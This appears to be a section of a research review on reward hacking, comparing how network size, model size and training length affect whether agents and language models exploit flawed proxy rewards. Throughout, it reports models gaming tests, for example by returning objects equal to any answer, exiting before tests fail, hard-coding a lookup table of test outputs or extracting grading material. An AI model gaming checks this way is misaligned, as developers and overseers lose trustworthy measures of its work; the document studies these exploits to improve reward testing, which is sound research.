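Pan and colleagues use parameter count as a proxy for capability, but acknowledge that larger models aren't always more capable. They cite *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, in which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies. The best width for the policy network depended on the task, and a network that was too wide could do much worse. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 units per layer, alongside value networks with 256. Wider value networks seemed to do no harm. However, the scores average performance over the whole training run, so slow learning lowers a wide network's score even if it finishes well.

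Two newer studies found milder effects. *RN-D* (2026) tested policy networks with widths from 64 to 512, trained with PPO while the value network stayed the same. Wider networks generally learned faster, but on a simulated humanoid the widest sometimes finished slightly behind. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports consistent but diminishing gains from width on a walking task in which the agent observes only velocities. If width mainly speeds up learning, some apparent effects of size may be effects of training length, because a small network might find the same exploit later.

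A deeper network can outperform a wider one that has many more parameters, so a tester who ranks agents by parameter count can get the order wrong. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach target positions. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. On a harder task, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall. In the humanoid environment, a network with 8 layers of 256 units and fewer than 2 million parameters outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048 units and about 35 million parameters.

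These gains depended on the training method. Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns to recognise which future states belong to the same run as the current state and action. When they tried soft actor-critic, which was used to train the 2022 glucose agents, adding layers beyond 4 either did not help or made performance worse. Deepening a glucose agent's network may therefore not make the agent more capable.

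Wang and colleagues also tested why depth helped. One network collected experience by acting in the environment, and a deep and a shallow network learned only from that experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was deep, but both did about equally badly when it was shallow. For reward testing, this suggests that a larger network won't learn an exploit if its training data contains nothing close to that exploit, and that enlarging the agent helps if it also leads the agent to explore more.

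The learning rate could also distort the comparison between network sizes. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that changing one setting while holding related ones fixed can mislead, so they varied the learning rate in every group of experiments. If Pan and colleagues' learning rates suited large networks better than small ones, the small networks may have looked safe only because they had learned less.

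The rise in proxy reward is some evidence that the larger networks were more capable, but a network that finds the exploit by luck also earns more proxy reward. Training every size on the true reward as well would be a useful control. If the larger networks then did better, that would show that the extra parameters had added some skill at the task.

Luck matters more when there are few runs at each size. Pan and colleagues probably trained only a few networks of each size, because Polynomaly has few policies per task, even allowing for the ambiguous ones left out. Suppose a tester trains one agent at each of six sizes, and every agent has a 50% chance of finding the exploit regardless of size. A clean threshold, where all the agents below some size behave well and all those above it exploit the reward, would appear by chance in 5 of the 64 equally likely outcomes, or about 8%.

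A single threshold is thus weak evidence, but Pan and colleagues found four among nine proxies. Under the same assumptions, four or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This calculation treats the experiments as independent, which they weren't, since several shared a simulator. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Later studies have reproduced the exploits but have not tested the effect of size. Laidlaw and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the 2025 study on repairing rewards all reused these environments, but with only one network size for each. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic network had 4 layers of 512 units. When they trained it on mean velocity, the median true reward of its five runs was about 55 thousand below that of ordinary driving. The standard deviation was only 3.5 thousand, so all five runs must have done very badly.

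Their COVID network had 2 layers of 128 units, the same size Kompella and colleagues used in 2020. They tuned the settings to produce reward hacking and started the network from a policy that imitated real and hand-written pandemic strategies. Under those conditions, a small network was capable enough both to do the task well and to fail it by following the proxy.

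## Larger language models trained on flawed rewards

A larger language model is usually more capable than a smaller one from the same family, so language models avoid one problem with the simulators. When researchers trained models of several sizes on the same flawed reward, the larger models exploited it more in some studies, less in others, and about equally in the rest.

### An early comparison with almost no effect

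Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. Then they optimised two GPT-3 policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against a proxy with 12 million parameters.

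They used PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which takes n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less. The two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. With best-of-n sampling the divergence depends only on n, so both policies must have peaked at about the same n. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

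Surprisingly, the larger policy did not exploit the weak reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that training mostly shifts probability among answers the policy could already give. If so, a larger policy would imitate the human demonstrations better at the start, but training would not push it any further toward exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The paper has a footnote about contradictory internal findings at OpenAI, where the authors worked. The footnote qualifies the claim that larger reward models need about as much data as smaller ones (roughly 2,000 comparisons) before they do much better than chance. It doesn't concern policy size.

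The result on policy size is also limited because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warned that they may have missed trends. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and expected that more capable models might break the pattern.

### Cases where larger models exploited more

The clearest increase with model size comes from programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite, and the true reward was the share passed in a complete suite. The incomplete suite had three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, quit before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

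A solution counted as a hack if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its true reward was below 0.1. Given equal training budgets, Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters had hack rates of 8%, 48% and 65%. Beigi and colleagues call the pattern threshold-like, but the rise could also be gradual, because the comparison includes no model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained, but don't report its hack rate in the size comparison.

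Some of the 17-point difference between 48% and 65% may be due to instruction tuning rather than model size. Beigi and colleagues also compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Their base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with hack rates between 45% and 50%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen model of that size ended above 48%. The 7-billion figure in the size comparison therefore seems to come from a base model, whereas the 14-billion model in their main experiment was instruction-tuned.

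The low rate at 1.5 billion parameters is harder to explain away, though it may partly reflect the length of training. The 14-billion-parameter model did not hack steadily until about step 164, late in its run, so the smallest model might also have started if it had trained for more steps.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers four policy sizes on story writing, a task with no test suite. A judge with 4 billion parameters compared pairs of stories by the policy, and training made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. One kind of judge, "answer-only", gave its verdict immediately, and the other, "thinking", wrote out its reasoning first. As before, a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator provided the Gold Elo, a chess-style rating computed from pairwise comparisons.

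Larger policies did better under answer-only judges. With thinking judges, the largest policy also reached the highest peak, but did so much earlier and then declined. The table shows when each policy peaked in runs of about 460 steps, and how much higher its peak was with an answer-only judge.

| Policy size | Peak under the thinking judge | Advantage of the answer-only judge at the peak (Elo) |
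|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end of the run | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end of the run | 113 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 |

An advantage of 302 points corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons. The choice of judge made a large difference for the largest policy, but for the smallest the difference was within the margin of error. The decline after the peak also looks like exploitation, because between steps 320 and 460 the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 while its Gold Elo fell from 803 to 501.

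The same study suggests that a developer with a weak thinking judge should enlarge the judge before the policy. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge averaged 1,402 over its five best checkpoints, while a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,488. With answer-only judges, the larger policy scored higher, at 1,645 against 1,513.

These results come from one run per curve, so an early peak at one size could be chance. Some of the high Gold Elo under answer-only judges may also come from an exploit that both the judge and the evaluator reward, rather than from better writing, because the evaluator was itself an answer-only model from the same family. In one setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training,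 it preferred the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half.

Exploits may also persist more in larger models once learned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that already hacked rewards and were then trained further for consistency. This training reduced hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where hacking increased by 23% on average. The researchers suggest that larger models carry out their exploits more coherently, which makes the behaviour more stable. The experiment did not train models of different sizes on the same flawed reward, so it provides little evidence about which sizes discover exploits.

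### Cases where larger models exploited less, or no more

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking fell steadily as model size increased. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless requests about an image and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged whether each response was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic answer that ignored the image.

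Under the simplest reward, the hack rate was 42.6% at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. A second reward, which also compared the response's words with a reference answer, lowered the rates to 25.5%, 16.6%, 14.5% and 11.9%, respectively. The 4-billion-parameter model with the second reward hacked slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model with the simplest one.

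The point values in the simple reward help explain the fall. The reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and deducted 3 for answering it. It gave 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and deducted 1.5 for refusing it. A model that could tell the two kinds of request apart therefore gained nothing by refusing harmless ones. Larger models are probably better at telling them apart, so they could earn the reward without needless refusals.

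The reward had another flaw that greater skill does not remove. It never checked whether an answer was correct, and it deducted 0.01 for each word. With a small bonus for exceeding five words, a 10-word answer to a harmless request received a reward of 1.5, while a helpful 100-word answer received 0.6. If all the answers in a group meet the reward's other criteria, GRPO magnifies even a small difference in length because it divides by the standard deviation. This may be one reason 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses scored worse than those from before reinforcement learning, even though fewer of them counted as hacks.

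Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the request, and much less for anything else. Exploiting this reward takes no skill, and no honest strategy earns as much. With GRPO, the hack rate stayed between 48% and 53% for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67% to 68%. The rate fell clearly only with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, from 67.2% to 45.5%. With the task and the reward fixed, the effect of size still depended on the training algorithm.

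Mahmoud and colleagues found no difference between model sizes in their rubric experiment. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as a lenient judge of medical answers. At all three sizes, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start of training and about 25 percentage points more by the end.

Any of these policies could benefit from the kinds of mistakes the judge made. Across the main runs, the judge's most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. It also accepted answers that were on the right topic but never made the required claim. However, the measure is a share of new credits, so two policies with the same share could have gained different amounts of undeserved reward.

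Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that more capable models exploit tests less, but they compared models that were already trained. Their agents built 30 pieces of software, from small parsers to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

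Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did much worse on the hidden tests, so they had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. But the models differ in training as well as size, and most of the gap didn't come from deliberate exploits. In a typical failure, an agent built a database that handled each kind of query correctly on its own but not in combination. The database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. A weak programmer trying honestly could produce the same result.

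The table summarises the studies that trained several sizes on the same flawed reward.

| Study | Policy sizes (billions) | Source of the proxy reward | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2, 6 | Small reward model | Peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5, 7, 14 | Incomplete tests | More hacking |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6 to 8 | Thinking judge | Higher but earlier peak |
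| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6 to 8 | Answer-only judge | Higher true reward |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 to 32 | Points for refusing or answering | Less hacking |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | Lenient judge with a rubric | No clear difference |

### When the exploit earns more than honest work

Much of this disagreement makes sense if larger models are better at both the intended task and the exploit. Training favours whichever strategy earns more proxy reward, provided the policy tries both. The invented figures below show the average proxy reward, out of 100, that each strategy would earn.

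| Situation | Smaller model | Larger model | Which model exploits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit takes skill and the task is hard | Honest 20, exploit 5 | Honest 45, exploit 90 | Only the larger |
| The exploit is easy and the larger model can do the task | Honest 55, exploit 70 | Honest 90, exploit 70 | Only the smaller |
| The exploit is easy and the task is hard for both | Honest 20, exploit 95 | Honest 40, exploit 95 | Both |

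The programming experiment resembles the top row. Its exploits require some knowledge of how Python and its testing tools work, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters may lack. The task was also hard even for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49%, then fell to 12% as hacking took over. The image experiment with the simple reward resembles the middle row, and the lenient medical judge probably belongs in the bottom row.

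The story-writing results are harder to classify because nobody has identified what the larger policies exploited in the thinking judges. Studies are also easy to sort into rows once their results are known. A real test would measure honest skill and exploit skill separately at each model size before training on the flawed reward, then predict which models will exploit it.

Some experiments vary one of these factors. Zhao and colleagues showed their agents more tests, including tests of combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agents apparently could do the work once the visible tests required it. On a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Extra tests seem to help when the agent can do the work honestly, but can widen the gap when it can't.

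*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers weaker evidence from the course of training. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising or started to fall. The models may have started cheating because they could no longer improve at the intended task, but the timing would look much the same if cheating came first and displaced legitimate solutions.

The same study suggests that the difficulty of the exploit matters. After training, every model cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and the highest rate on the harder set was 14%. The researchers think harder problems also make cheating harder. Lyu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in mathematics, but their junk answers take no more effort on a hard problem than on an easy one. Harder tasks may therefore encourage exploitation only if the exploit stays easy.

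In the middle row of the table, someone testing the reward with a larger model than they plan to deploy would see it behave well, and the smaller planned policy would then exploit the reward. If an exploit takes skill, it is reasonable to assume that a stronger agent is more likely to find it. When the exploit is easy, the tester also needs a run at the planned size, or tasks hard enough that the larger model can't earn the reward without the exploit.

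### Counting in steps or in KL divergence

Another possible explanation is that the studies measure progress differently. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while the story-writing study locates the peaks by training step. If a larger policy changes more with each step, it could peak after fewer steps than a smaller one but at the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues observed the reverse. Their 6-billion-parameter policy moved less far from its starting point than the 1.2-billion-parameter one in the same number of steps. Since the two peaked at almost the same divergence, the larger one must have needed more steps to reach its peak. Counting in steps therefore widens the disagreement between the two studies, because the larger policy peaked later in the 2022 study and earlier under the thinking judges.

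The required difference in speed would also be large. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that held for the story-writing runs, the 8-billion policy would need about six times the 4-billion policy's divergence at any given step, since (320/130)² is about 6. The training methods differ, so this isn't impossible. The surviving divergence figures can't show whether this happened, because the researchers cannot fully reconstruct how those figures were processed.

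A comparison within the story-writing study is stronger evidence against this explanation. With an answer-only judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. If larger policies moved faster under this training method, it should have peaked early with both kinds of judge. The early peak seems to depend on both a capable policy and a particular judge.

When a tester compares model sizes, the result still depends on whether training is measured in steps or in divergence from the starting model. After the same number of steps, a larger model may look safe because it has diverged less. Comparing models at equal divergence ignores how long each would take to reach that point, which a developer with a fixed training budget wants to know.

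### Evidence from frontier models

The most capable current models are far more capable than those in these experiments, but the effect of size is hard to isolate among them. Developers seldom publish parameter counts, and they usually change the training data and rewards with each new model.

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives finished models chains of tasks to complete with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0% in all four task families. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 stayed below 1%. Training made a larger difference, with reinforcement learning raising the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%, according to Zhao and colleagues' account of the benchmark.

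Exploit rates on this benchmark rose sharply once chains reached five tasks. An agent can test and correct its own work on the first four tasks, whereas the fifth is graded by criteria it can't check, such as hidden data. The jump fits the idea that models exploit more when honest success is harder to achieve, though longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat.

A low hacking rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It tried various ways to get the grading material out of the testing software. Its predecessor had a hacking rate of zero on Thaman's tasks. The gap could reflect differences between the models as well as the tasks, but Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start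 to hack on harder variants.

Results from comparing several frontier models are just as mixed. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, except among Claude models. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating, and extra capability can't help it succeed honestly. SpecBench's tasks can be solved honestly, and more capable models had smaller gaps on them.

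Even in SpecBench, a strong model produced the most extreme exploit. OpenAI's Codex agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up when tested. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

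Cheating can also raise the scores used to rank frontier models by capability. Rogero reports that Cursor used an auditor model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. If a comparison ranks models by scores like these, any link between capability and cheating may exist partly because cheating raised the scores.

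## Training for longer than planned

Of the four ways to make the agent more capable, training it for longer is the easiest, because the tester can continue the planned run past its last step. Comparing network sizes takes a separate run for each size, and perhaps a different learning rate each time. A single long run is enough to compare training lengths, since every saved checkpoint is an agent with a different amount of training. The planned agent is one of those checkpoints, so the test only requires running the extra steps.

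Some training settings can keep the extra steps from having much effect. If the planned recipe lowers the learning rate to zero by the last step, the extra steps will barely change the agent unless the tester keeps the rate up. A penalty on KL divergence can also limit further change. Gao and colleagues found that divergence levelled off under the stronger penalties they tried, and that a penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping early. Doubling the length of a run with such a penalty may therefore add little optimization power.

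Chance events in a run also affect its later checkpoints. If the agent happens to find an exploit at step 200, the later checkpoints will probably use it too, so ten bad checkpoints are not ten independent failures.

### A proxy that passed one test and failed another

Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the game Riverraid. The true reward favoured staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell.

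Yet in the network-size test, a proxy with the same flaw was one of the four that did no harm. The paper describes the goal slightly differently for the two tests (scoring points in one, staying alive in the other), so the true rewards may have differed. Even so, a tester who had varied only network size would have approved a proxy that longer training showed to be flawed.

The two results are compatible because the size experiment compares large networks with small ones after training, so it can miss a decline during training. If networks of every size had passed their best point, all would have lost some true reward, but the larger networks could still score no lower than the smaller ones. Alternatively, the size runs may have stopped before the decline began.

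An agent that learns to crash less often gains on both rewards. Once it survives about as long as it can, most of the remaining proxy reward may come from movements that the true reward penalises more heavily than the proxy does, which would explain the decline. This result covers one proxy in one game, but the other three proxies that passed the size test might fail a longer run in the same way.

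### When the true reward peaks

For language models, Gao and colleagues found formulas that describe the rise and fall. They measure how far the policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to training length. The gain in true reward since the start of training, R, is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

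R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly exploitation then lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the size of the reward model, but β shrank as the reward model grew, so the true reward peaks later with a larger reward model.

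The true reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is βd.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run, and d grows by 1 every 100 steps. The peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The designers plan to stop at step 300.

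| Training steps | d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (planned) | 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 450 (peak) | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 600 | 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 900 | 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

A tester who doubled the training length and compared only the two end points would find 1.68 and 1.70 and see nothing wrong. Tripling the length reveals the problem, as would scoring a few checkpoints between steps 300 and 600 precisely enough. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak. If d keeps growing steadily, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one ends with no gain.

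The peak's location is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from about step 450 to about step 1,030. A designer who estimates β from a short run could easily misjudge how much longer it is safe to train.

Best-of-n sampling takes less compute to reach its peak, but it is a poor substitute for a long training run. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. A tester can therefore sample enough answers to see the decline begin, but not enough to see how far it goes. Gao and colleagues also warn against using divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning needs more divergence both to improve the true reward and to damage it.

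In one example of best-of-n selection, the prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one that a small proxy reward model scored highest was "A sponge", which had a true reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers described a tornado and had a true reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole and had a true reward of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts, so a tester who follows a handful of prompts may see no trend.

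Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either fit the data less well or extrapolated worse.

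The formulas assume that the reward stays fixed, but some developers collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. If α and β stay the same after each update and the distances add up, splitting training into k equal stages raises the total gain by βd log k. In the example above, three stages of 300 steps would gain 3 × 1.68 = 5.04, compared with 1.09 for 900 steps against one fixed reward model. For such a developer, the relevant distance is how far the agent trains between updates, and a long test against a fixed reward would underestimate the gain from the full run.

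### Later tests of the formulas

A policy can pass its peak even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the true reward, they used GPT-4's preferences between the models' summaries and the dataset's own. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

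But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The choice matters when extrapolating beyond the data, because with the quadratic the gain reaches zero at twice the distance of the peak rather than 2.7 times. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the gain rises and then falls than they are for either formula's prediction of how steeply it falls.

The decline can also begin well within a normal training run. When Rafailov and colleagues allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and the smallest model began to decline almost immediately. Someone who had planned a full pass would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint for the best policy.

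Divergence is an unreliable measure of how close a policy is to collapse, because a level that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training method that rewards varied answers instead of applying the usual KL penalty. For models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion parameters, similar divergence came with a severe loss of true reward.

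How long a developer can safely train also depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified setting where the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy's divergence is at most K, the gain is at most

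σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more training cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 to it. If the divergence limit was 10 before, and divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the developer can train for only about 11% longer.

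Aouad and colleagues tested the role of M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true reward closely followed the square root of log M, though for the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written and never trained a policy against these reward models. The experiment therefore tests how much a given amount of data can support, but not what a policy might learn to write over a long run.

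### Rewarding a hidden word

The formulas treat exploitation as a smooth loss, whereas Prime Intellect measured how long individual exploits take to spread. In the forest-story experiment, the company trained the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a hidden bonus for one word at a time, in runs of 100 steps with 128 answers each.

| Hidden word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
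|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Extending a 15-step run to 45 steps would have let three more words, "midnight", "ocean" and "copper", reach half of the stories. Among words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting share meant reaching that level 3 to 5 steps sooner. Rarer words took longer, and their timing was less predictable. From "copper" to "midnight", each doubling saved about 12 steps.

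Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit the model has some chance of producing, however rare. The experiment supports this only for exploits above a certain frequency. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. If so, the word's real frequency could be anything from under 0.01% to nearly 0.9%, and it may not have been rarer than "copper". An exploit that appears once in a million answers is far below this range.

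Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a coding model with a higher initial rate of hacking could take longer to reach the point of hacking in half of its answers than one with a lower initial rate. The initial rate alone therefore doesn't determine how soon hacking becomes frequent.

The bonus for "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. The share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect interprets this as a switch from atmospheric fairy tales to adventures, where naming a day of the week is less odd. The bonus for "copper" changed little else, since a copper key fits easily into a forest story. A tester who doesn't know which flaw to look for might notice a shift like this before working out its cause.

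In another set of runs, the difficulty of the honest task changed how quickly the model learned the hidden word. The model had to write short texts that obeyed rules such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The hidden word was "silver", and the reward was

(1 − w) × task score + w × bonus

where w is the weight of the bonus. The instructions and the bonus stayed the same, but the company changed how it computed the task score.

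| How the task score worked | Task score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the task was impossible or trivial. The model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers get the same task score, whether 0 or 1, the model can learn only from the bonus. When some answers follow more rules than others, the task score and the bonus compete.

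Lyu and colleagues also found more exploitation on hard problems, but they had no trouble with it on easy ones. Their result probably differs from Prime Intellect's because of the rewards. Their judge never scored a junk answer higher than a correct one, so a model that could solve the problem gained nothing by cheating. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the task score, so the model could still increase its reward by pursuing the bonus after it had mastered the task.

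Longer training can therefore expose a flaw in another way, besides giving a rare exploit more time to spread. An agent that starts with plenty to learn may eventually master the intended task or get stuck on it, and after that the exploit is one of the few ways left to increase its reward. The Riverraid result fits this account, and so does *Countdown-Code*, in which models began to cheat around the time their true reward stopped rising. A designer who continues a run because the score has levelled off is training under these conditions.

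Prime Intellect also reports that a model with 3 billion parameters learned the hidden word more slowly, and suggests that it had more capacity to improve at the honest task. With no special instructions, the exploit took hold at step 66, against step 64 for the smaller model. The smaller model took 58 steps in a similar run in the difficulty experiment, so the two-step gap may well be chance. The gap was wider with instructions not to write about metals (step 53 against 41). With permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, the larger model did not take up the exploit within 100 steps, while the smaller one did so at step 51.

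These experiments are cheap enough to extend or repeat many times. Prime Intellect says the effect can be demonstrated in 30 minutes for $0.64. For a large model, though, the extra steps may cost as much as the planned run, so a tester needs some idea of how many would be worthwhile.

### Exploits that take hundreds of steps, or never appear

Flaws in the same judge can appear after very different amounts of training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on following instructions. A language model scored the answers, and they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the gap between the two scores had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring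 answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, medical questions | Onset, following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Step 68 | None |
| Specific words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| A fixed format | None | Step 301 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 460 | Step 478 |

A 400-step run would have exposed four of these eight flaws, and a 500-step run would have exposed six. The untrained model produced self-praise in 95% of attempts when asked, so difficulty doesn't explain why this exploit appeared late. Learning the task probably worked against it, because answers containing self-praise were less likely to be good in the first 60 steps. The features that appeared early were about as common in good answers as in bad ones.

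How long a test must be also depends on how much reward an exploit earns. Raising the bonus for specific words in medical answers from 0.3 to 1.0 made the exploit begin at step 70 instead of step 133. An exploit that earns only a little extra reward may appear only in a much longer run, although the planned agent may also be less likely to learn it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model would have found the two remaining features with much more training, because both are rare in their settings. The runs can't confirm this, because at step 500 an exploit that would take hold at step 2,000 looks the same as one that the model will never try.

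Extra training does little to reveal a very rare exploit. Suppose the policy produces the exploit once in a million answers. A run of 100 steps with 128 answers each has about a 1.3% chance of producing it at least once. A run ten times as long raises the chance to about 12%, and reaching 50% would take around 5,400 steps. Even if the exploit appears once, that may not be enough for training to amplify it.

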